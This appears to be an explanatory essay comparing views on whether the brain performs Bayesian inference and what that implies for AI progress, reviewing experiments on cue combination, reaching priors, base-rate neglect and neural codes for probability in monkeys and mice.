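Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for insights into AI safety, agrees with Cannell that most of the brain is a learning system. In his terms, the cortex, the cerebellum and several other regions learn from scratch. They begin like a neural network with random weights and are of no use to the animal until they have learned something, although the way they learn is a product of evolution. He places the innate drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

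In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, Byrnes argues that AI researchers have not yet found the brain's learning algorithm. He doubts that language models will lead to AI that can do everything people can, and expects such AI to come from a different kind of system that learns more like the brain does. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. A small team could do that within a few years, and a large company could do it within weeks if the work could be divided up.

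Unlike Cannell, Byrnes assumes that an algorithm much better than today's methods remains undiscovered. Suppose this algorithm needs a thousandth of the computation for the same result, and developers' computing power grows fourfold each year. Discovering it would then have the same effect as about five years of growth in computing power, because 4⁵ is 1,024. In Cannell's view, researchers already have an algorithm about as good as the brain's, so no such gain remains.

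Byrnes's premise doesn't guarantee a sudden jump, however. If researchers found the algorithm in ten parts, each doubling efficiency, the total gain would be the same as if they had found it all at once, but it could take years. A new learner might also need a long education. Children learn from parents, teachers and other children, and an artificial cortex without similar help might not do anything remarkable. But deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language after schools brought them together around 1980, so human learners evidently don't need adults to teach them a complete language.

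The best evidence for Byrnes's premise is how little data people need to learn. Language models are evidence against his claim that AI needs a new algorithm to reach human level, and this evidence grows stronger as they improve. But they could reach that level inefficiently, and a better algorithm might then still produce a jump in capability.

### Neuroscience and the origins of deep learning

The history of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, partly supports Yudkowsky's expectation that strong AI would not come from neuroscience.

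The basic unit of artificial neural networks came from the study of the brain. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used similar units in the perceptron, a machine that could learn. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge in one place, while others respond to it across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima modeled both kinds of cell in a 1980 network, a forerunner of the convolutional networks that transformed image recognition in the 2010s.

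Backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the loss, has a weaker connection to the brain. Cannell does not consider it biologically plausible, and suspects that the brain uses something closer to target propagation. In 2017, researchers working on machine translation developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Developers trained these models on descendants of chips made for video games.

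Yudkowsky was therefore largely right that engineers would not have to copy the brain's algorithms, although they borrowed more from its structure than his comparison with birds and aeroplanes suggests. His criticism of simple, general methods in his 2002 paper was less accurate. He mocked the claim that early neural networks had the same parallel architecture as the human brain, suggesting that an earthworm's brain was a better comparison, and he expected general intelligence to require a carefully designed set of subsystems. Developers instead produced language models with a wide range of abilities by training a fairly uniform architecture on enormous amounts of text. Yudkowsky did accept that neural networks could learn many kinds of problem with enough computing power, but he regarded this as different from general intelligence.

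This history also counts against Tooby's claim that more transistors would not help, because larger networks with more training did become more general. It is weaker evidence about people because, as one commenter on *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* pointed out, AI enthusiasts have often announced that the brain works like whichever technique was successful at the time.

### The four views compared

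The literal and descriptive views are mainly about how the brain works, so they imply little about the limits of machines. Yudkowsky, Cannell and Byrnes draw conclusions about AI, but each relies on premises beyond Bayes' rule.

| Question | Yudkowsky | The brain literally performs inference (Hohwy, Clark, Friston) | Bayesian models only describe (Bowers and Davis, Mangalam) | The brain is a general learner (Cannell, Byrnes) |
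|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good is human behaviour? | Accurate only where people have evidence and a good enough prior | Close to ideal where the brain's model suits the task | Often good, but shortcuts may explain it | Good where people have had enough experience |
| What should neurons show? | A few Bayesian parts among many makeshift ones | Signals for predictions and prediction errors | Nothing in particular | A shared way of learning across much of the cortex |
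| What do trained networks contain? | Bayes-structure, if they are accurate | Inference, if they use a generative model | Possibly no Bayesian mechanism, even if their answers look Bayesian | Cannell: much the same method as the brain. Byrnes: a different method |
| How much room is there above human level? | A great deal | No direct implication | No direct implication | Cannell: plenty, mainly through more computation. Byrnes: plenty, perhaps suddenly |
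| Where do goals come from? | From whichever kind of mind the builders produce | In active inference, from expectations about outcomes | No claim | Cannell: from training, which in language models distils human minds. Byrnes: largely from innate drives or their artificial counterpart |

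## Do people and animals behave as Bayes' rule predicts?

Experimenters have compared people's judgements with Bayes' rule since at least the 1960s, and the results depend heavily on the task. People come close to what the rule predicts when they combine signals from two senses or correct a movement, but they often fall far short when they reason about written probabilities. Part of this difference comes from how researchers choose and score their tasks.

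### Combining sight and touch

Suppose a woman looks at a small bar while gripping it between finger and thumb. By sight it seems 55 mm tall, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. By touch it seems 60 mm tall, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. She gives sight a weight of w and touch the remaining 1 − w. If the errors of the two senses are independent, the variance of her combined estimate is

w² × 1² + (1 − w)² × 2²

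| Weight on sight | Combined estimate | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 mm | 1 | 1 mm |
| 0.9 | 55.5 mm | 0.85 | 0.92 mm |
| 0.8 | 56 mm | 0.80 | 0.89 mm |
| 0.7 | 56.5 mm | 0.85 | 0.92 mm |
| 0.5 | 57.5 mm | 1.25 | 1.12 mm |

The variance is lowest where its slope, 2w − 8(1 − w), equals zero, which happens at w = 0.8. The same step with any two variances gives the general rule that each cue's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance:

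weight on sight = (1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 1/1.25 = 0.8

Her best estimate is therefore 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 60 = 56 mm. The inverse variances add up to 1.25, so the combined variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.89 mm, smaller than for either sense alone. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if all heights are equally probable beforehand, because multiplying the two bell-shaped likelihoods produces a bell curve centred on 56. The estimate of the apple's width in earlier sections followed the same rule, with a prior in place of the second sense.

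Splitting the weight equally would be worse than ignoring touch. But a weight of 0.7 or 0.9 raises the standard deviation by only 3%, so someone can use the wrong weights and still be nearly as accurate as the ideal observer. A good experiment therefore has to measure the weights as well as the accuracy.

Ernst and Banks (2002) did both, with four people who did not know the purpose of the experiment. The bar was virtual. A mirror showed it as a pattern of dots in depth, and two motorised devices pushed back against the finger and thumb. The experimenters first measured the smallest difference in height that people could reliably notice with each sense alone. For touch it was about 8.5% of the bar's 55 mm. For sight it was 4% with a clear picture and 20% when the experimenters scattered the dots most heavily. Since variances are proportional to the squares of these thresholds, the rule predicts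 the weight on sight:

clear picture: 8.5² / (4² + 8.5²) ≈ 0.82

noisiest picture: 8.5² / (20² + 8.5²) ≈ 0.15

They then let people see and feel the bar at the same time, but made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm, and found which ordinary bar seemed equally tall. As the picture got noisier, the matching height moved from the seen height towards the felt one, about as far as the rule predicted. The smallest height differences people could notice were also close to the predictions.

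The experimenters gave no feedback and changed the noise at random between trials. Each bar appeared for one second, so people must have set the weights within that second. They could not have learned a table of correct answers during the experiment, though they could have learned one from a lifetime of handling things. The study is less informative about priors because its predictions assume a flat prior. It also tested only small conflicts between the senses, and Ernst and Banks expected that people might disregard one sense if the conflict was large.

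Monkeys can also adjust the weight they give each sense from trial to trial. In *Dynamic Reweighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues during Self-Motion Perception*, Fetsch and colleagues (2009) asked monkeys and people to judge their direction of travel from a moving scene and from the balance organs of the inner ear. The monkeys relied less on the scene when it was less reliable, but some members of both species gave the balance organs too much weight. This kind of error is common, and *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* cites a series of studies in which people overweighted one of their senses. The direction of the adjustment is therefore better established than its size.

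### Learning a prior for reaching

Körding and Wolpert, in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), tested whether people use a prior they have only just learned. Ten people reached for a target without seeing their hand, while a cursor represented the finger. The computer shifted the cursor by an average of 1 cm to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, the cursor either appeared for a tenth of a second, as a clear dot, a small cloud of dots or a larger cloud, or did not appear. Each person made 2,000 reaches, and the researchers analysed the second thousand.

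When the cursor did not appear, people aimed an average of 0.97 cm to the left of the target, which almost exactly cancels the average shift of 1 cm. When the cursor did appear, an ideal observer would use the inverse-variance rule to combine the observed shift with the learned average. The table shows the best estimate when the cursor seems to be 2 cm off, using the levels of visual uncertainty that Körding and Wolpert inferred from people's errors.

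| Feedback | Visual uncertainty | Weight on the learned average | Best estimate of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dot | 0.36 cm | 0.34 | 1.66 cm |
| Small cloud | 0.67 cm | 0.64 | 1.36 cm |
| Large cloud | 0.80 cm | 0.72 | 1.28 cm |
| None | unlimited | 1 | 1.00 cm |

People relied more on the average as the feedback became blurrier. This counts against a simple alternative explanation, that they learn by trial and error how far to correct for each cursor position. They saw where the cursor ended up only on trials with the clear dot, so a correction learned that way should have been the same for the clouds. In a second experiment, six other people faced shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart. Their reaches fitted a prior with two peaks 4.8 cm apart, give or take 0.8 cm.

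The match with Bayes' rule is looser than the table suggests. Körding and Wolpert had no separate measure of how precisely people saw the cursor, so they inferred it from the same reaches they wanted to explain, and they claimed only a qualitative match.

*On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (Duffy, Igan and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the individual trials and concluded that the evidence for optimal learning came from averaging across trials. On trials without feedback, people corrected about 0.29 cm more for every extra centimetre in the last shift they had seen. The running average of all the shifts they had seen had no detectable effect. But that average barely changes after a thousand trials, and the estimate of its effect had a standard error of about 0.9, which is too large to rule out much. The same analysis implies that people also corrected by about 0.69 cm whatever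 the last shift was, which they would not have done if they were merely copying it. People seem to have kept an average that favoured recent trials. This is not ideal when the shifts come from a fixed distribution, but it is sensible if conditions tend to change.

Duffy and colleagues also argue that people were more sensitive to the clouds than to the clear dot. When the cursor flashed up 1 cm further to one side, its apparent final position moved by 0.32 cm for the dot, 0.44 cm for the small cloud and 0.48 cm for the large one. Their interpretation looks doubtful, because someone who fully corrected for the feedback would finish on the target wherever the cursor had appeared, giving a figure of zero. The larger figures for the clouds therefore suggest that people corrected less for them, as Körding and Wolpert had claimed, although Duffy and colleagues report that other measures also support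 their own conclusion. The criticism about recent trials is stronger, and it weakens the claim that people learned the distribution optimally.

### Illusions as good guesses

An ideal observer can be wrong in predictable ways. One example is the slow-speed prior described earlier, which makes faint objects seem slower. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, centred this prior on zero. In a simplified version of their model with one direction of motion,

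perceived speed = measured speed × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

If the noise variance is one-ninth of the prior variance, a pattern moving at 10 degrees per second appears to move at 9. If the pattern is so faint that the two variances are equal, it appears to move at 5. Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers speed up in fog.

The model also predicts errors in perceived direction. Through a small window, we can see a straight edge move only at right angles to itself. The sides of a narrow, slanted rhombus run in nearly the same direction, so its true motion is uncertain when it is faint. The prior then favours the slowest motion that roughly fits, and a narrow, faint rhombus moving horizontally appears to move diagonally. The sides of a fat rhombus point in more varied directions and together determine its motion. Weiss and colleagues showed three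 people a series of faint rhombuses from narrow to fat, with 100 presentations each. As the rhombuses got fatter, the perceived direction turned gradually towards the horizontal, as predicted.

The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. Weiss and colleagues set it by hand for each experiment, but no setting would make the model predict that people see narrow rhombuses more accurately than fat ones, so the results could have contradicted the theory. Most of the other data came from earlier experiments, some with a single subject. The model also got some details wrong, including exactly how apparent speed depends on contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, described the earlier model's agreement with the data as qualitative and proposed a refined model.

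### Everyday predictions

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) extended the idea from perception to reasoning. They asked two groups of students, of 208 and 142, to make nine kinds of prediction, including the lifespan prediction described earlier. In a typical question, students predicted a film's total takings from its takings so far. The researchers based their priors on public records, which included 5,302 films and 1,000 poems.

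Different priors call for different rules of prediction. Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of a total T is proportional to T raised to the power −γ. Assume that someone is equally likely to ask about a film at any point in its earnings. If it has taken t so far, the probability that the total will exceed x is then (t/x) raised to the power γ. The best guess, in the sense of being equally likely to be too high or too low, is

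t × 2^(1/γ)

The best guess for a real film's total takings is about 1.5 times its takings so far, so a film that has made $40 million should finish at around $60 million. The reigns of pharaohs follow a different curve, for which the best guess adds a constant to the time so far. For the real distribution of reigns, that constant is about 6.5 years.

The students' median answers for lifespans, film lengths, film takings, poem lengths and terms in Congress were statistically indistinguishable from the ideal answers. Their answers for cake baking times were also close. For pharaohs' reigns, they used the right kind of rule but guessed too high. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years. A prior with that median implies adding about 12 years to the time already reigned, which fitted the original answers well. For a pharaoh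 11 years into his reign, a good reasoner with accurate knowledge would predict a total of about 17 years, and one with the students' beliefs would predict about 23.

The study compared the ideal Bayesian predictions with the median answers of many people, each of whom answered only one question on each topic. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* (2008) objects that a crowd can match a distribution none of its members knows. The study is therefore better evidence of what a group of students knows collectively than of how individuals reason.

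*How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (Marcus and Davis, 2013) made a broader attack on Bayesian models of reasoning. A blog post by one of the researchers they criticised, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014), divides the attack into two charges. The first, "task selection", is that modellers report tasks on which people look Bayesian and leave out evidence from other tasks. The second, "model selection", is that they adjust the model to each task. In a supplement to their paper, Marcus and Davis reran several models with small changes. They applied one model, unaltered, to a closely related task about balance beams, and recalculated the predictions for poems with a prior they considered more accurate or more relevant.

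Goodman, Frank and colleagues defended the Bayesian models in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). In their answer, *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis conceded only one point, about a model of communication. They maintained that modellers could build several equally plausible models for each task, and that no theory determined which one to use.

The criticism about task selection is only partly fair to Griffiths and Tenenbaum, who reported their failure with the pharaohs. But they asked mostly about quantities that students meet in daily life, and people who predict film lengths well may not weigh evidence well in a murder trial. The criticism about model selection is harder to dismiss, because researchers can derive more than one prior even from public records. For example, a friend who reads a line of poetry aloud probably didn't pick the poem at random from a website, so the poems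 on that website may not give the right prior.

### Ignored base rates and cautious updating

Psychologists who studied written problems had found much worse reasoning. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test for it wrongly gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. If the test catches every real case, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20, and

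posterior odds = 1/999 × 20 ≈ 1/50

The probability of disease is therefore about 2%. Eleven people gave that answer, while 27 said 95%, which follows from the likelihood ratio alone. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect because it ignores the base rate, which is the prior.

Older research found that people change their minds too little. The psychologist Ward Edwards (1968) described an experiment with two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, replacing each one, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Because there are four more red draws than blue, the odds that the bag is the mostly red one are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. People typically say between 70% and 80%. The evidence is worth 4.9 bits, but someone who answers 75% has updated by only 1.6 bits.

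The two errors seem to point in opposite directions, but a single formula can describe both:

posterior log odds = a × prior log odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Under Bayes' rule, the weight on the prior (a) and the weight on the evidence (b) are both 1. The doctors who answered 95% gave no weight to the prior and full weight to the evidence (a = 0, b = 1). For someone who says 75% about the chips, b is about a third, and a makes no difference because the prior odds are even. People can give too little weight to the prior in one problem and too little to the evidence in another.

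The value of b also varies with the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) reports that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. The authors suggest that people know which way to change their minds but not by how much. Someone who can't tell how strong a piece of evidence is might reasonably treat it as about average, which would produce both errors. The market results make it harder to blame the errors on confusing laboratory instructions.

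The wording of a problem strongly affects how well people reason about it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that students reasoned correctly about 16% of the time when problems gave percentages and about 46% of the time when the same problems gave counts. The medical problem becomes much easier when it says that, of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and about 50 of the healthy ones also test positive. People who get the percentage version wrong may therefore be able to take a prior into account but lack a method for handling percentages. Even with counts, though, more than half the answers were wrong.

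### Suboptimal perception

In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*, Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018) reviewed a large literature on failures in perception and sorted the findings into eight classes. People set a poor criterion (the amount of evidence they require before saying something is there), let it drift, or fail to adjust it when they should. They make bad trade-offs between speed and accuracy. Their confidence does not match their performance, and they give cues the wrong weights. They also show various illusions and biases.

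The base rate matters in perception too. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* measured how far people moved their criterion when one answer was more common than the other. In a standard model, the ideal movement is the natural logarithm of the prior odds, divided by d′, a measure of how easy it is to see the difference. At odds of 3 to 1, an observer should move the criterion by 0.55 units when d′ is 2, but by 2.2 units when d′ is 0.5. People strayed further from the ideal as the contrast fell, which is when the prior should have influenced them most. The study found no sign of a difference between the autistic and comparison groups.

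In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) concluded from four experiments on choices among several options that most of the information in the senses is lost before the decision. An ideal observer in the dim kitchen would keep the probabilities of "apple", "tomato" and "ball", and could fall back on the second most probable if the thing turned out not to be an apple. Someone who kept only the best guess would have to look again or pick at random. This loss is easy to miss in experiments with two options, which most researchers have used.

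People can depart from Bayes' rule even in simple visual tasks. In *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration*, people judged whether two line segments belonged to the same line. A rival model described their choices better than the Bayesian one, and their accuracy differed significantly from the best possible given their visual noise.

Someone who falls short of optimal accuracy may still be using a Bayesian method. If the correct weights for sight and touch are 0.8 and 0.2, one person might lose accuracy by always weighting them equally, which is the wrong rule, and another by aiming for the correct weights but varying from trial to trial. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that many earlier studies could not distinguish a wrong strategy from imprecise computation. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* tries to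 separate such causes by comparing models that all apply Bayes' rule but differ in whether they have a noisy prior, occasional lapses of attention, or a tendency to choose at random from the posterior.

Rahnev and Denison want the field to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal. They recommend building models that specify the likelihood, prior, cost function and decision rule, and then testing whether the same model explains behaviour across many tasks. This would partly answer the criticism that modellers choose priors after the fact. Researchers would still have some use for the ideal observer, because they need a standard to tell when information has been lost.

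### How much depends on the task

People come closest to the ideal observer in low-level perception and movement, where they estimate one or two quantities and have a lifetime of practice. They are furthest from it when dealing with written probabilities, many alternatives and unfamiliar base rates. But people also misjudge contours and predict film takings well, so the pattern doesn't divide neatly into good perception and poor reasoning. Experience may explain more of it. Körding and Wolpert's subjects had a thousand practice reaches to learn the prior, while the Harvard doctors read theirs once in a sentence.

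Studies of perception and studies using written problems also judge people by different standards. Perception researchers usually measure a person's sensory noise and test only how well the person uses the noisy signals. In Ernst and Banks's noisiest condition, people could not reliably see a difference of less than about 11 mm in a 55 mm bar, yet they counted as near-optimal. A written problem contains no sensory noise, so every departure from the right answer counts as an error of reasoning.

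Researchers also chose tasks to suit their aims. Those who wanted to understand successful perception studied cues that people combine every day, while those who wanted to expose faulty reasoning wrote problems in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Neither set of tasks is a fair sample of what minds do, so averaging the results wouldn't show how far people generally are from the ideal. The experiments are least informative about open-ended thinking, such as designing an engine or planning a research programme, because nobody can calculate the ideal observer's answer to such problems or has measured how far short of it people fall.

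## Do neurons represent probabilities and prediction errors?

Behaviour alone cannot settle how a brain works, so neuroscientists have looked for priors, likelihoods and prediction errors in the activity of neurons. Neurons mostly communicate in spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly uniform size, so a code for probability has to use the number of spikes, their timing, or which neurons send them. Knill and Pouget had almost no relevant recordings in 2004. Researchers now have plenty, but they still disagree about how neurons represent uncertain beliefs. Supporters of rival codes describe this disagreement in a joint review, *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024).

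### Population codes

Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006), in *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes*, proposed that a group of neurons can encode a whole likelihood curve at once, and that the brain can multiply two such curves by adding spikes. The idea depends on the noise in neurons. A neuron that responds to the same apple twice will usually send different numbers of spikes. A common approximation is Poisson noise, under which a neuron that sends f spikes on average has this probability of sending exactly r:

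P(r) = fʳ × e⁻ᶠ / r!

Suppose one visual neuron sends 4 spikes on average for an apple and 2 for a tomato, while another sends 2 for an apple and 4 for a tomato. During one glimpse the apple-preferring neuron sends 5 spikes and the tomato-preferring neuron sends 3. The likelihood ratio in favour of an apple is

(4/2)⁵ × (2/4)³ = 2⁵⁻³ = 4

The factorials cancel because they are the same for both fruits. The exponentials cancel because the two averages add up to 6 either way. So each spike from the apple-preferring neuron is 1 bit of evidence for an apple, and each spike from the other neuron is 1 bit against.

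Now suppose a similar pair of neurons responds to touch and sends 4 and 3 spikes, a likelihood ratio of 2. If a third pair adds up the spikes it receives from the first two pairs, its counts are 9 and 6, and its likelihood ratio is 2⁹⁻⁶ = 8. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because it multiplies the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence, and 4 × 2 = 8.

The same reasoning covers quantities such as height. For a group of neurons with independent Poisson noise, the log-likelihood of a stimulus s is, as *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* sets out,

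log L(s) = Σ rᵢ log fᵢ(s) − Σ fᵢ(s) − Σ log rᵢ!

where fᵢ(s) is the average response of neuron i to that stimulus. The last term does not depend on s. Neither does the middle one, if the neurons' preferred stimuli are spread evenly enough that the group's total activity is about the same for every s. What remains is a sum of spike counts, each multiplied by a fixed curve. Adding the counts of two groups with the same curves therefore adds their log-likelihoods, which multiplies their likelihoods.

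If each neuron responds most to one height and less to others along a bell curve, the likelihood is also a bell curve. Its centre is the average of the neurons' preferred heights, weighted by their spikes, and its variance is the squared width of the response curves divided by the total number of spikes. With response curves 8 mm wide, the bar from the previous section, which seemed 55 mm tall by sight and 60 mm by touch, could look like this:

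| Neurons | Total spikes | Centre of the likelihood | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 64 | 55 mm | 64/64 = 1 |
| Touch | 16 | 60 mm | 64/16 = 4 |
| Sum of the two | 80 | 56 mm | 64/80 = 0.8 |

The bottom row is exactly the ideal observer's estimate. No neuron had to calculate a weight, because the more reliable sense sent more spikes.

Real neurons often vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, and their noise is correlated. Ma and colleagues showed that addition still works for a wider family of "Poisson-like" noise, in which the log-likelihood remains a weighted sum of spike counts. Addition fails if changing the viewing conditions also changes the weights.

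### Sampling codes

In a sampling code, a neuron's activity at any moment represents one possible value, and the spread of its activity over time represents the uncertainty. The woman judging an apple's width has a posterior centred on 2.2 inches in bright light, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 inches, and one centred on 2.8 inches in dim light, with a standard deviation of about 0.89 inches. If a neuron's activity represented width, it would fluctuate around a different value in dim light, and the fluctuations would be about twice as large. The main prediction of *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) is that this variability directly encodes perceptual uncertainty. *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons* gives a more detailed proposal, in which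 the connections among neurons store the prior and the randomness of their spikes generates the samples.

Each code makes a different calculation easy. A brain that samples can find the probability that something is an apple, whatever the lighting, by ignoring the neurons that represent lighting and counting how often "apple" comes up. A brain that uses a population code would have to add probabilities, which it can't do by adding spike counts. But sampling takes time. A neuron that produced an independent sample every 20 milliseconds would need half a second to produce 25, whereas a population code can represent the whole curve as soon as the spikes arrive.

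Some evidence from macaque monkeys fits the sampling theory. The responsiveness of neurons in their visual cortex fluctuates from one viewing of a pattern to the next, and the size of the fluctuations depends on how uncertain the pattern's orientation is. This relationship is roughly the same for two ways of making the orientation uncertain. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, compared variability in the macaque primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes, with the variability expected from inference suited to natural images. Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli (2025), in *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability*, extended the approach to variability shared by pairs of neurons.

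These findings do not rule out population codes, because the two codes can describe the same neurons. Shivkumar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple model of the primary visual cortex in *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*. The model's neurons draw samples of how strongly various features are present in an image, but an experimenter studying the image's orientation would find that the same neurons' firing rates form a population code for orientation. Haefner and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the brain infers the quantity an experimenter varies. They add that few studies compare several codes directly, so much of the evidence for one code may support its rivals equally well.

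### Uncertainty in a monkey's visual cortex

In *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*, Walker and colleagues (2020) tested whether the likelihood in a monkey's brain predicts its decisions. The monkeys sorted tilted patterns into two categories that had the same average tilt but different spreads, one narrow and one wide.

The best strategy for this task depends on how uncertain the animal is about the tilt. Suppose the categories are equally common and have standard deviations of 3 and 15 degrees. An animal whose estimates of tilt are typically off by 1 degree should choose the tight category whenever a pattern seems within 5.7 degrees of the average. If its estimates are typically off by 6 degrees, the limit should widen to 9.8 degrees, because a pattern that seems 8 degrees from the average could easily be closer.

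Walker and colleagues recorded many neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of monkeys and used machine learning to turn the activity on each trial into a likelihood curve for the tilt of the pattern the monkey saw. The full curve predicted the monkeys' choices better than a single best estimate of the tilt. This held even among trials with the same tilt, so differences in difficulty between patterns did not fully explain the result. When the curve was broader, the monkey tended to behave as if it were less certain.

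This is much better evidence for the implementational claim than good performance alone. But the researchers did not cause the fluctuations they observed. A lapse of attention could make the visual cortex noisier and separately change the decision, which would produce the same relationship in the recordings.

### A prior throughout the mouse brain

The largest search for a prior comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that trained mice on one standard task in many laboratories. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) analyses recordings from 242 brain regions in 139 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The pattern appeared on the right in 80% of trials in some blocks and in 20% in others. Each block lasted 20 to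 100 trials, and no cue told the mouse when a new one began.

On about one trial in nine, the pattern had zero contrast, so the mouse could rely only on its prior. The mice chose correctly on 58.7% of these trials, compared with 61.1% for a simulated observer programmed with the task's rules. That observer guessed each side in proportion to its probability of being correct. Always choosing the likelier side would have scored higher, so the mice fell short of the best possible performance by more than 2.4 percentage points.

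The researchers then tried to read the ideal observer's prior from neural activity in the half-second that ended a tenth of a second before each pattern appeared. This is easy to do badly. The prior changes slowly over a session, and so do recordings when a probe shifts in the brain, so the two can match by accident. For each session, Findling and colleagues generated 1,000 imaginary sequences of trials that the mouse never experienced. They counted a session as evidence only if the activity matched the real prior better than it matched 95% of the imaginary ones. Activity in many regions passed the test:

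| What the researchers read from the spikes | Regions where they found it, out of 242 |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer's prior, before the pattern appeared | 73 (30.2%) |
| Log odds of that prior | 92 (38.0%) |
| True probability for the block | 47 (19.4%) |
| Ideal observer's prior, in the tenth of a second after the pattern appeared | 43 (17.8%) |

About 12 regions would pass a test at this level by chance. When the researchers added images of the cortex from six other mice and applied a stricter correction for false positives, 58 regions remained. These included the primary visual cortex, the relay that sends it visual signals, and areas for planning and movement. In one session, 160 neurons in part of the frontal cortex accounted for 28% of the variation in the prior.

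The signal might only reflect mice leaning or looking towards the side where they expect the pattern. In 65 of 171 sessions, the researchers could read the prior from video of the animals' bodies. When they subtracted the part that the video predicted, they could still read the remainder from neural activity. A similar check on eye position gave the same result for the visual areas. The signal also predicted what the mice did, most strongly when the pattern was invisible and hardly at all when it was clear, as expected if it represents a prior.

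But the mice estimated this prior imperfectly. The model that best described most of them keeps a running average of the animal's own recent choices, weighted towards the last five or six. Suppose a faint pattern appears on the left and the mouse wrongly chooses right. It gets no water, so an ideal observer would conclude that the pattern was on the left and count the trial as evidence for a left-hand block. But a mouse that averages its choices would count it as evidence for a right-hand block. Both the animals' behaviour and their neural activity showed the effects of this mistake. Mice using this shortcut do only 1.9% worse than they would with the ideal prior.

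The result gives the literal view some support on representation but counts somewhat against it on calculation. Much of the brain, including early visual areas, carries something that works as a prior, which fits theories in which higher areas send predictions down to lower ones. But the brain produces this prior with a crude rule of thumb, much as one would expect if it is built from makeshift parts, as Yudkowsky describes. The recordings also don't show which code neurons use to represent probabilities. Log odds could be read from the spikes, as a population code requires, but a prior over only two possibilities is too simple to distinguish between the proposed codes.

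*Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* (Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2024) found a more local pattern using a different task, in which male mice judged tones while one answer earned a larger reward than the other. The auditory cortex carried information about the sounds regardless of which answer the mice expected to earn a larger reward, while the medial prefrontal cortex combined that expectation with the choice. The studies need not conflict, because expecting a reward is different from expecting a stimulus, but they suggest that the mouse brain handles different kinds of expectation differently.

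### Surprise or fatigue?

Besides priors, the standard form of predictive coding requires some neurons to carry the estimate and others to carry the error. The best candidates for error neurons lie in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, near its surface. When a mouse runs, the scenery should move past it. If experimenters stop the scenery in virtual reality while the mouse keeps running, neurons in those layers of the visual cortex respond. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) counts these responses as evidence of prediction errors.

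A network can respond to a mismatch without separate error neurons, however. *Prediction mismatch responses arise as corrections of a predictive spiking code* (van Driel, Rudelt and colleagues, 2023) models neurons whose spikes predict the incoming signal. When an unexpected stimulus arrives, the neurons fire extra spikes to correct their representation. A recording from such a network would show a burst of activity at each surprise, even though no cell specialises in errors. Predictive coding with error neurons is therefore only one way for a brain to predict its input.

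Many other experiments leave it unclear whether the brain is predicting anything. They usually use an oddball sequence, in which an animal hears one tone repeatedly and, rarely, a different one. Neurons respond more to the rare tone. They might be signalling a prediction error, but neurons also respond less to any input they have just received repeatedly. The rare tone activates neurons whose responses have not been weakened in this way, so it would produce a larger response even without prediction. *How (not) to study deviance sensitivity and predictive coding in auditory cortex* reviews this problem.

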